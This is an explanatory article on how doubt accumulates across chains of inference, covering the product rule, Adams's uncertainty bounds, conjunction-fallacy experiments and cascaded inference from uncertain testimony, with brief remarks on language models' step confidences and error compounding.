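# How people track accumulating doubt across a chain of inferences, and whether machines can do the same

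## What happens to probability along a chain of inferences?

A chain of inference is a sequence of steps in which each step uses the result of the one before. For example, a historian might infer a secret meeting from a letter, an agreement between two ministers from the meeting, and a planned war from the agreement. Doctors also reason in chains when they work back from a symptom to its cause, as do language models (programs that produce text) when they write out their reasoning line by line before answering. A mistake at any step can leave the conclusion without support, and probability theory has a short rule for how doubt accumulates. Psychologists study whether people's sense of doubt follows that rule, and philosophers dispute whether a rational person must become less sure with every step.

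The arithmetic matters because arguments, forecasts and machine reasoning all reach a conclusion through many steps, each of which may look safe. People will trust a long chain too much if they judge it by how safe its steps look. If they only multiply the steps' probabilities, they will sometimes trust the conclusion too little.

### Three quantities and one rule

Suppose a villager reasons that tonight's storm will close the mountain pass, that the supply truck will therefore not arrive, and that the shop will therefore have no bread tomorrow. Step confidence is how sure a reasoner is that one step is right, given that the earlier steps are right. For the second step, it is the probability that the truck doesn't arrive if the pass closes. Chain confidence is how sure the reasoner is that every step so far is right. After the third step, it is the probability that the pass closes, the truck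 doesn't arrive, and the shop has no bread. Conclusion probability is the probability that the shop has no bread tomorrow for any reason, including one outside the chain, such as the baker being ill.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, prompted language models to output two such numbers after each step, a step confidence and an "on-track" confidence that all steps so far are correct. On-track confidence is the same as chain confidence in this section.

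The rule that connects step confidence to chain confidence comes straight from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of the A cases in which B also holds:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). For a third step, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same move again:

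P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

For any number of steps, chain confidence equals the step confidences multiplied together, each conditional on the steps before it. This is the product rule. If the villager's step confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, chain confidence is about 0.65.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), illustrated the rule with three urns, of which two hold only white balls and one holds only black. A ball from urn C is white with probability 2/3. If it is white, the urn of black balls must be one of the other two, so a ball from urn B is white with probability 1/2. Both balls are therefore white with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Multiplying 2/3 by 2/3, without updating after the first draw, gives the wrong answer of 4/9.

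No factor in the product is greater than 1, so chain confidence can never rise when a reasoner adds a step. It holds level only if the new step is certain given the earlier ones. When every step has the same step confidence, the product is a power, and powers of a number below 1 shrink quickly:

| Step confidence | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
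| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Chain confidence falls below one half at the fourteenth step if step confidence is 0.95, and at the 69th step if it is 0.99. A reasoner needs a step confidence of about 0.9995, or one error in two thousand steps, to be 95 percent sure of a hundred-step chain.

Laplace illustrated the same effect with a report that twenty witnesses pass along in turn, each with a reliability of 9/10. Multiplying the reliabilities gives less than 1/8. He compared the loss to looking through panes of glass, where one pane leaves an object distinct but several hide it. He thought historians had neglected this loss too much. He believed mathematics was exempt because its most distant consequences are as certain as the principles they come from. That is true of a perfect proof,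 but a person checking a long proof still has some chance of missing an error on each line.

Two mistakes are easy to make with the rule. One is to judge a chain by the average of its steps. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 average 0.95, the same as ten steps at 0.95, but chain confidence is 0.55 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. The other mistake is to count doubt twice. If someone who reports being "80 percent sure of step five" has already allowed for the chance that step three was wrong, then 0.80 is not a step confidence in the sense above, and multiplying it by the earlier figures counts that doubt again.

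### When the premises depend on one another

The product rule requires conditional probabilities, but a reasoner often has only a separate probability for each premise. The probability that all the premises hold also depends on how their errors overlap.

Ten premises that each have probability 0.95 can have a joint probability anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. Out of a hundred equally likely cases, each premise is false in five. If all ten are false in the same five cases, they are all true in the other 95, so the joint probability is 0.95. If each is false in a different five, at least one premise is false in fifty cases, and the joint probability is 0.50. The familiar figure of 0.60 comes from multiplying the ten probabilities, which assumes that the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some gives no information about the truth of the others.

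The product rule holds in all of these cases because the step confidences change with the overlap. If the failures coincide, the first step has confidence 0.95 and every later step has confidence 1, since a case that passes the first test passes them all. If the failures never coincide, the first step has confidence 0.95, the second has 90/95 (0.947), and so on down to 50/55 (0.909) for the tenth. These ten confidences multiply to exactly 0.50.

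Errors tend to coincide when the premises share a source. If one clerk copied ten figures, they are probably either mostly right or wrong in several places, so the chance that all ten are right is higher than the 0.60 that independence would give. Less often, one error makes the others less likely, as in a lottery. With a thousand tickets and one winner, the statement that any given ticket will lose has probability 0.999. The probability that all thousand such statements are true is zero, because one ticket must win, whereas independence would give 0.37.

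### Adams's limit on the doubt in a conclusion

A reasoner who doesn't know how the premises' possible errors overlap can still find an upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty. The American philosopher Ernest Adams worked out the general theory in the 1960s and 1970s, defining a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Patrick Suppes first proved this basic result of the theory in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013).

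In a valid argument, whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false too. The probability that at least one premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, and it equals that sum only if no two premises are ever false together. So if three premises each have a 1/11 probability of being false, the conclusion's probability of being false is at most 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises the limit to 4/11.

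Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, added a partial converse. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, then some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or to 1 if the sum exceeds 1. No tighter general bound is therefore possible. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, an argument that needs twenty of them guarantees nothing about the probability of its conclusion. An argument with three or four premises, the usual number in a logic textbook, still guarantees its conclusion a probability of at least 0.8.

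People can also estimate the total doubt in a chain mentally by adding the doubts of its steps instead of multiplying their confidences. Five steps at 0.99 confidence give a total doubt of 0.05, and the exact figure is 0.049. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.50, and the exact figure is 0.40. The shortcut always overstates the doubt, and it becomes useless as the total nears 1. A hundred steps at 0.99 give a total of 1.00, while the product rule gives 0.63.

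An argument is much safer if it does not need all its premises. Adams and Levine consider a telephone survey in which each of a thousand people says "I am a Democrat", and each answer has an uncertainty of 0.02. The conclusion "all thousand are Democrats" could logically have probability zero, but the conclusion "more than 900 are Democrats" has an uncertainty of at most 0.2. The second conclusion fails only if at least 100 answers are false. Since the expected number of false answers is at most 20, this can happen in no more than a fifth of cases.

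Even 0.2 is far more doubt than anyone would feel about such a survey, and Adams and Levine attribute the difference to independence. Their bounds assume the worst arrangement of errors that is logically possible. If three premises each have an uncertainty of 0.1, the uncertainty of the conclusion "at least two of these are true" can be as high as 0.15, but it is 0.028 if the errors are independent. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" when it looks like pure logic but depends for its strength on an assumption of independence, which is a claim about the world and can be wrong.

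Adams's theorem runs in one direction only. It limits how improbable a conclusion can be, and leaves open how probable it can be.

### Why a conclusion can be likelier than its chain

The villager's chain has a confidence of 0.65, but the shop can run out of bread in other ways. Suppose that if the chain fails somewhere, the shop still has no bread one time in ten. The conclusion probability is then 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1, or about 0.68. In general, for a chain whose steps, if right, make the conclusion true:

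conclusion probability = chain confidence + (1 − chain confidence) × (probability that the conclusion is true although the chain failed)

The last term is never negative, so conclusion probability is at least as great as chain confidence. How much greater depends on the question. A ten-step argument at 0.95 per step has a chain confidence of 0.60. If it concludes that a stranger's bank code is 4417, a broken chain would give the right code about once in ten thousand times, so the conclusion probability is also about 0.60. If it concludes that a certain bridge will still be standing next year, the conclusion probability is much higher than 0.60, because that was nearly certain even without the argument.

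Chain confidence is easily confused with the probability of the conclusion. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, written at the US Army's behavioural research institute, described analysts who reason from reports to the posture of enemy forces, from posture to indications, and from indications to what the enemy will do. They held that confidence in a conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weakest step. This is true of chain confidence, because every other factor in the product is at most 1, but not of the conclusion's probability, since an attack that was 90 percent likely on other grounds stays likely when one report turns out to be doubtful. In their models, doubt reduces the force of the evidence, which statisticians measure by the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false).

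A chain of reasoning can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. Theron collected 2,017 of four models' solutions to mathematics problems in which a checking model had found a wrong step. Of these, 231 (about 11 percent) still reached the right answer, and the share ranged from 7 to 17 percent across the four models. Each model's problems were ones it sometimes solved and sometimes missed, so these figures may not hold for very easy or very hard problems.

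Pham, Le and Luu (2026) found a much higher figure in *GRACE*, a collection of reasoning traces in which models answer questions about given passages. Human annotators marked each step as faithful to the passage or not. Among traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 percent ended in the correct answer. But a step the passage does not support may still be true, for instance if the model drew on something it had learned elsewhere. The traces were also picked for being hard to judge. The 49.5 percent therefore probably overstates how often models reach the correct answer despite a false step, and Theron's 11 percent is the better guide for mathematics.

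### The two-state chain

A chain of inferences that contains errors can still end in a true conclusion if two errors cancel. A student who drops a minus sign in one line of algebra and a second one two lines later may still get the right number. In the simplest model of this, people pass along a message that can take only two values, such as "the door is locked" and "the door is open". Each person passes on the message they received with probability r and reverses it with probability 1 − r, independently of the others.

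Let y be the probability that the message is right after some number of links. The message is right after one more link if it was right and the link kept it, or if it was wrong and the link reversed it.

new y = r × y + (1 − r) × (1 − y)

Now measure how far y stands above one half, and call that distance d, so that y = 1/2 + d. Substituting this into the equation gives new d = (2r − 1) × d. Each link multiplies the distance by the same factor. The message starts out right, so d starts at 1/2, and after n links the probability that the final state is right equals

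1/2 + 1/2 × (2r − 1)^n

With r = 0.9 and five links, the factor is 0.8 and its fifth power is 0.328, so the conclusion is right with probability 0.66. The probability that every link is right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. The difference of about 0.07 is the probability of exactly two or exactly four reversals. *Artificially Unintelligent*, on the mathematics site Cut the Knot, gathers five derivations of the formula, several of which count these even numbers of reversals directly.

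| Links (r = 0.9) | Every link right | Final state right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

The left-hand column of probabilities approaches zero and the right-hand column approaches one half. At twenty links, at least one link has almost certainly failed, and the message is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his main treatise on probability, had already solved a wider version. An urn holds n numbered tickets, someone draws one, and a line of witnesses passes on its number. A witness who fails to repeat the number names one of the others at random. If each witness is truthful with probability p, then after r witnesses the report is right with probability

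1/n + (n − 1)/n × ((np − 1)/(n − 1))^r

With two tickets this is the two-state formula. With an unlimited number it becomes the plain product, because a second error has a negligible chance of restoring the true number. A chain of five witnesses, each correct with probability 0.9, has a 0.62 chance of ending on the true number with four tickets and a 0.60 chance with ten. Errors that cancel therefore matter for yes-or-no questions but hardly at all when there are many possible wrong answers.

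As the line of witnesses grows, the probability given by the formula approaches 1/n, the probability the ticket had before anybody spoke. Laplace's twenty witnesses in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* leave a report with a probability below 1/8 if there are very many possible reports. If the question is whether an event happened, and the odds were even to begin with, the same witnesses leave a probability of 0.51. A long and doubtful chain therefore gives little reason to believe its conclusion but no reason to disbelieve it.

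In both models a later link corrects an earlier one only by luck, but a reasoner can also notice an error and go back. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) examines a well-known objection to language models, which Miranda credits chiefly to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The objection is that if each word or word-fragment has an error probability e, a text of length T is fully correct with probability (1 − e)^T, which shrinks towards zero. Miranda writes that the algebra is sound but assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. Miranda instead proposes a chain with two states, on track and off track, and some probability of getting back on track at each step. If a reasoner goes off track with probability 0.01 per step and recovers with probability 0.05, the probability of being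 on track after a hundred steps is 0.83, compared with 0.37 under the plain product. Miranda offers this model as a hypothesis to test on language models that work with a proof checker. The size of the gain depends on the recovery rate, which for most human and machine reasoning nobody can determine from the steps alone.

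## Do people lower their estimates when more things must all be true?

Under the product rule, confidence in a chain can never rise as a reasoner adds steps. Psychologists have mainly used conjunctions, statements that two or more things are all true, to test whether people's estimates follow this pattern. A chain of inference is a conjunction whose parts build on one another, so the results apply to chains too. People usually lower their estimates too little when more things must be true, and a well-chosen extra condition often makes them raise the estimate instead.

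### Bets on repeated draws

The Israeli psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel studied the question with gambles. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a bet on one event and a bet on a series of such events. The bets involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw:

| Bet | Share of red marbles in the bag | Player wins if | Probability of winning |
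|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% | one draw is red | 0.50 |
| Conjunctive | 90% | all seven draws are red | 0.48 |
| Disjunctive | 10% | at least one of seven draws is red | 0.52 |

Drawing seven reds in a row, with a 0.9 chance of red on each draw, has a probability of 0.9 to the seventh power, or 0.48. Drawing at least one red in seven tries, with a 0.1 chance each time, has a probability of 0.52, because the chance of missing all seven times is also 0.48. A significant majority preferred the bet on seven reds to a single draw with a 0.5 chance of winning, and people also preferred the single draw to the bet on at least one red. In both comparisons, most people chose the bet they were less likely to win.

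The bets differ by only two wins in a hundred, so these choices show the direction of the error but not its size. Budescu and Fischer (2001) report in *The same but different* that most people also prefer a lottery ticket that pays only if several likely events all happen to a simple ticket of equal value. People also prefer lotteries whose early stages are likelier than the later ones. A chain of inferences that starts with its most likely steps may therefore look stronger than the same steps in another order.

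Psychologists often explain Bar-Hillel's result by anchoring, in which a person starts from a number at hand, adjusts it in the right direction, and stops too early. In these bets, that number is the probability of one draw. Someone who starts at 0.9 and moves down too little ends above 0.48, and someone who starts at 0.1 and moves up too little ends below 0.52.

People also adjust too little when they multiply in their heads. In one experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest.

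Anchoring makes plans look safer than they are. A project that needs seven things to go right, each with probability 0.9, fails slightly more often than it succeeds, but its planners are likely to start from the 0.9 and adjust too little. People also underestimate the chance that some part of a complicated machine will fail, because they start from the small chance that any given part will.

### The conjunction fallacy

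Bar-Hillel's players had to judge how fast a probability shrinks. In an easier test, people judge only which of two statements is more probable. "A and B" cannot be more probable than B alone, because B is true whenever both are true. Tversky and Kahneman, who had proposed the anchoring explanation nine years earlier, found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people break even this rule.

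Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy, because it breaks the rule that two things can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone. They argue that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how well a statement matches their picture of the person, and Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than a bank teller. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

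Statistical training reduced the error less than Tversky and Kahneman expected. In a version with eight statements to rank, 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science, all with advanced courses in probability, ranked the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller. Training helped when the two statements stood out. On a rating scale, only 36 percent of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses made the error.

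Knowing the subject did not stop people from rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case histories, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, and shortness of breath is typical. Across five cases, an average of 91 percent ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

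Recent studies find the same effect in larger samples. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the Linda problem to 2,058 American adults, each of whom rated only one of the two statements on a six-point scale. The average was 2.43 for the bank teller and 3.38 for the feminist bank teller, and the effect reappeared when the same people answered again some weeks later. Since nobody compared the two statements, the result shows that the extra detail raises ratings, but not that any one person contradicted themselves.

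How well an added detail fits the description matters far more than whether a detail is added. In *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* (2024), researchers divided 358 New Zealanders into groups that read descriptions of different people, including one known for repeatedly helping others. For that person, 49 percent made the conjunction error when the added detail was that the person was religious, compared with 5 percent when it was that the person was an atheist, although either detail makes the statement less probable.

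### Did people misread the question?

Critics reply that many of these answers are sensible responses to a different question. Some suggest that people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the statement to say that she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. The error rate fell, but 57 percent of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher. The physicians were told that a patient could have several of the conditions, and 60 of the 62 whom the researchers asked afterwards confirmed that they had read the symptoms that way.

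Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) offer another explanation in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*. They argue that the everyday meaning of "and" does not always match its logical meaning, so many supposed errors are reasonable readings of ordinary language. For example, "We invited friends and colleagues" covers people who are only one or the other. Tentori and Crupi (2011) dispute that this can account for the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman had already found evidence against the idea. In 1980 they asked 93 people about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, and 72 percent ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". A second group marked which sequences of won and lost sets fitted each statement, and nearly all read the statements as a logician would.

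A third reply is that people take "probable" to mean "plausible" and pick the better story. If so, they should stop making the error when the question avoids the word. Tversky and Kahneman offered 60 people a $10 bet on one of the two statements about Linda, and 56 percent still chose the conjunction. Later experimenters who combined bets with unambiguous wording found that people made the error as often as they did with ordinary questions.

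Another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests avoided the words "probable" and "and". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones and asked 260 students to choose a sequence and bet that it would appear in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so the longer sequence could never appear without the shorter one. Starting from any given roll, the shorter sequence has probability 2/243 and the longer one two-thirds of that. Yet 65 percent of those playing for real money chose the longer sequence, probably because its mix of colours looks more like the die. When the researchers showed a new group written arguments for each of the two sequences, 76 percent picked the right argument.

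Misreading therefore explains some of the errors but not all of them. Presentation has a larger effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students wrongly gave a higher figure for the second question. When students were asked how many of 100 men fit each description, the error rate fell to 25 percent. It fell to 11 percent when they also estimated how many men were over 55 before judging the combination.

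The psychologist Ralph Hertwig went further, arguing that frequency formats, which ask "how many out of 100", eliminate the effect. Kahneman disagreed, so the two ran a joint test with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?*, report that frequency formats alone did not eliminate the effect under any wording, but that it disappeared under some wordings when they also removed the unrelated statements from the list. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the experiment with 1,032 people. They found the effect for Linda but not for James, the other character, and found no sign that ambiguous wording caused it.

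Error rates in these experiments range from 5 percent to more than 90 percent, so no single figure can represent how often people make this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman also point out that they designed their problems to produce it.

### Averaging where the rule says multiply

Representativeness explains why the feminist bank teller wins, but it gives no formula for an estimate. The Swedish psychologists Peter Juslin, Håkan Nilsson and Anders Winman proposed one. In their account, people combine probabilities by adding up weighted shares of them, which amounts to taking an average, when they should multiply. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, write the rule for two events as

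estimate = β × (smaller probability) + (1 − β) × (larger probability)

where β is a weight between 0.5 and 1. They set β at 0.8, so that the less likely event counts for most.

Suppose a parcel leaves the warehouse on time with probability 0.8, and a parcel that leaves on time arrives on time with probability 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the chance that it does both. A weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on the smaller probability and 0.2 on the larger, gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. This is higher than the smaller probability, so it is an example of the conjunction fallacy. An average of two different numbers lies between them, so anyone who uses this rule makes the error whenever the two probabilities differ.

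The error from averaging grows with the length of the chain. If a third step has probability 0.95, the right answer falls from 0.40 to 0.38. Someone who averages the running estimate of 0.56 with 0.95 instead raises it to 0.64, because the new step is more probable than the running estimate. With seven steps at 0.9, the average is 0.9, the same as for one step. The experiments tested only pairs of events, so applying the averaging rule to longer chains is an extrapolation.

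In their first experiment, Nilsson and colleagues had 29 students learn the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching samples. The students then estimated the probability of drawing a particular marble from one box, and of drawing both of two particular marbles from different boxes. On average, they overestimated the single draws by 0.03 and the pairs by 0.18. With more practice, they ranked the pairs more accurately from likely to unlikely, but still overestimated them by 0.17. The averaging formula predicts this, because averages rise and fall with the true values but are higher.

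The researchers then compared the two rules on students who gave consistent answers. Averaging better predicted the answers of 14 of 19 students in the first round and 13 of 21 in the second, and multiplication better predicted the rest.

Students overestimated more when they had to remember their earlier estimates. In a second experiment with 41 students, about half could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. They overestimated by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for the students who relied on memory. By the last round, eight of the 20 students with visible estimates made conjunction errors on fewer than a tenth of the questions, and six made them on more than nine-tenths. Those six were also the most consistent from one round to the next, so their errors came from a stable rule rather than careless guessing.

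Averaging the probabilities of the steps can be a reasonable strategy. People rarely know these probabilities exactly, and Juslin and his colleagues found in simulations that averaging rough estimates ranks conjunctions about as well as multiplying those estimates does. They also think averaging is easier to do in the head. It works well enough for choosing the safer of two plans, but it can badly mislead someone who needs to know whether a plan is likely to work at all.

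The formula fails in a newer experiment. Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025), in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, showed 162 people a jar of 90 blue and 10 yellow balls and asked how likely various results of three draws were. People overestimated every combination except three blues, which has a true probability of 0.73. Averaging would put three blues at 0.90. Abel and colleagues call the answers conservative, meaning people avoid extreme figures and give unlikely and likely combinations similar probabilities. On average, people rated "blue, blue, yellow" about 15 percentage points below three blues. The true gap is 65 points, or 49 if people took the colours to be in any order. People who reported feeling more in control gave the combinations even more similar probabilities.

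Conservatism does not explain Bar-Hillel's bets, where all the probabilities were close to one half. Averaging also fails as an explanation when two events seem to belong together. Tversky and Kahneman described a student runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06. Nearly half of 96 students thought he was more likely to run the second half in under 1:55 and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one. Averaging can't produce this judgment, because an average of two probabilities can't be higher than both.

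People often give inconsistent probabilities for events that can happen only once. Khemlani and colleagues (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people for the probability of one event, of another, and of both. On 56 percent of trials, no consistent set of probabilities could produce the three answers. The estimate for both events can be too low as well as too high. If A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.7, both must happen with probability at least 0.3, because otherwise the probability that neither happens would be negative. People gave inconsistent answers on 51 percent of trials when they judged the single events first, and on 62 percent when they did not. Like the health survey and the visible estimates in the marble experiment, this suggests that people judge a conjunction better after estimating the probability of each part.

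### Causal chains

In a causal chain, the added condition is a cause or an intermediate stage of the event being judged. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Half were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than a thousand people. The others were asked about an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of extreme answers) was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood together.

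Experienced forecasters also gave a higher estimate when more things had to be true. At a conference in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Their average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the break together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

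Even an undramatic detail, such as a motive, can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told students about Mr. P., an importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. When half the students were told that Mr. P. had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the other half were told that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50 percent did. They found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself, and does not come to mind unprompted.

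The health survey suggests that when people judge how likely a cause and effect are together, their estimates shift towards how likely the effect is if the cause occurs, but they don't simply answer that easier question. Students who made the error estimated, on average, that 45 percent of the sample were men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group estimated that 59 percent of the men over 55 had had one. If the students had simply answered the easier question, the two estimates would have been about the same.

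The inconsistency may also arise partly because people underestimate the probability of the shorter statement. Someone who hears only about a flood may not think of earthquakes and may put the chance too low. Someone who hears about the earthquake has learned of one way a flood could happen, and can reasonably raise their estimate. The two estimates are still inconsistent, since a flood from any cause must be at least as likely as a flood from an earthquake.

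Other experiments found that an added link lowers belief. Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, showed people identical data on how often a cause went with an effect. They told some people that the cause produces the effect directly, and others that it works through an intermediate stage. In all seven experiments, people judged the effect less probable, given the cause, when they knew about the intermediate stage. Stephan and colleagues call this the "paradox of knowing more".

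The added link should not have changed the estimate here. Suppose 72 of 100 patients who take a drug recover, and a biologist then discovers that the drug works by raising the level of a hormone. The 72 percent already accounts for every patient whose hormone level failed to rise. Stephan and colleagues think people confuse discovering a stage that was always there with adding a new stage to a simpler process. A new stage would give the process one more place to fail, so lowering the estimate would be right.

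In both groups of experiments, people adjusted their estimates wrongly. Adding an earthquake to the statement about a flood raised their estimates, though it could only make the statement less probable. Adding an intermediate stage between a cause and its effect lowered their estimates, though it should have made no difference. The most likely reason is that people saw the added link differently in the two cases. Those judging the flood had little idea how one might happen, so the earthquake gave them a reason to expect it. Those judging the cause and effect already had data on how often one followed the other, so they saw the intermediate stage only as another thing that could go wrong.

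If this is right, an added link raises belief when it explains how something could happen, and lowers belief when the listener already accepts that it happens. To raise belief, the link must also fit the rest of the story. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether one man had had a heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55, the error rate was 29 percent, but it was 58 percent when both facts were about the same man.

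People's judgments also depend on the kind of link in the chain. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, studied causal chains that include a person's deliberate act, as when a new tax reduces smoking because shopkeepers decide to stop selling cigarettes. People tend to treat such an act as a rival explanation and no longer see the first cause as a good explanation of the result.

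The idea that a link works as either a reason or an obstacle is still a conjecture, because it combines results from experiments that asked different questions. Tversky and Kahneman gave people no data and asked how likely a whole scenario was, while Stephan and colleagues gave people data and asked how likely the effect was once the cause had occurred. An experiment that added the same link for people with and without data would test the idea.

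## Do people carry doubt about one step into the next?

Tversky and Kahneman asked people how likely a whole story was. More often, people reason from a piece of evidence to a question that it does not settle directly. If a witness says that the defendant was at the scene of a burglary, for example, the court must judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there points to guilt. This is cascaded inference, in which the evidence bears on the final question only through one or more uncertain intermediate facts. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, credit the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore with first pointing out that most reasoning from evidence has this form.

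A careful reasoner who doubts a witness would carry that doubt into the judgment of guilt. Experiments since the 1970s show that people usually carry over too little of it, and in some tasks none.

### What an uncertain witness is worth

Suppose the defendant would have been at the scene with probability 0.9 if guilty and 0.1 if innocent. If the court knew that the defendant was there, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. But the court has only the word of a witness who is right 80 percent of the time. The witness may place the defendant at the scene correctly, or may do so by mistake when the defendant was somewhere else:

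P(testimony | guilty) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(testimony | innocent) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The likelihood ratio of the testimony is 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8. It is much lower than 9 because an innocent defendant was probably somewhere else, which gives the witness many chances to make a false sighting. False sightings account for 0.18 of the 0.26.

A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, knowing for certain that the defendant was there would raise the probability of guilt to 0.90, but the testimony would raise it only to 0.74.

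The witness's reliability also limits the likelihood ratio. Even if only a guilty person could have been at the scene, the testimony would have a ratio of at most 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Schum and Martin worked out the ratios for many forms of trial evidence, and found that where a weak link falls in the chain makes no difference as long as each event depends only on the next one. For example, testimony from a witness who is right 90 percent of the time, about a fact with a probability of 0.8 if the suspect is guilty and 0.2 if innocent, also has a ratio of 2.8.

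The rarity of the reported fact does matter. A fact with probabilities of 0.40 under guilt and 0.10 under innocence has a likelihood ratio of 4, and so does one with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01. When the facts are reported by the witness who is right 80 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.7 for the first and 1.1 for the second, because most reports of a very rare event are mistakes.

A chain can even point the wrong way if the witness's honesty depends on whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose the witness is the only other suspect. If the defendant is guilty, the witness has no reason to lie and is right 80 percent of the time, as before. If the defendant is innocent, the witness is the burglar, who always places the defendant at the scene if the defendant was there and does so 80 percent of the time if not. The testimony still makes it slightly more likely that the defendant was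 there, and being there still points to guilt. But the testimony has a probability of 0.74 if the defendant is guilty and 0.82 if the defendant is innocent, so it favours innocence.

### Three shortcuts

The full calculation requires a reasoner to consider both that the witness may be right and that the witness may be wrong. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, a US Army study, describes simpler methods that people might use instead. In the "as if" method, the reasoner treats the report as perfectly reliable. In the best-guess strategy, which Johnson takes from Steiger and Gettys's *Best Guess Errors in Multistage Inference* (1972), the reasoner decides which intermediate fact is most likely and reasons from that alone. A reasoner may also lower the result to allow for the doubt. One simple way is to multiply the likelihood ratio by the witness's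 reliability, which gives 9 × 0.8 = 7.2.

| Method | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| As if certain | 9 | 0.90 |
| Best guess | 9 | 0.90 |
| Shaded best guess | 7.2 | 0.88 |
| Both possibilities weighed | 2.8 | 0.74 |

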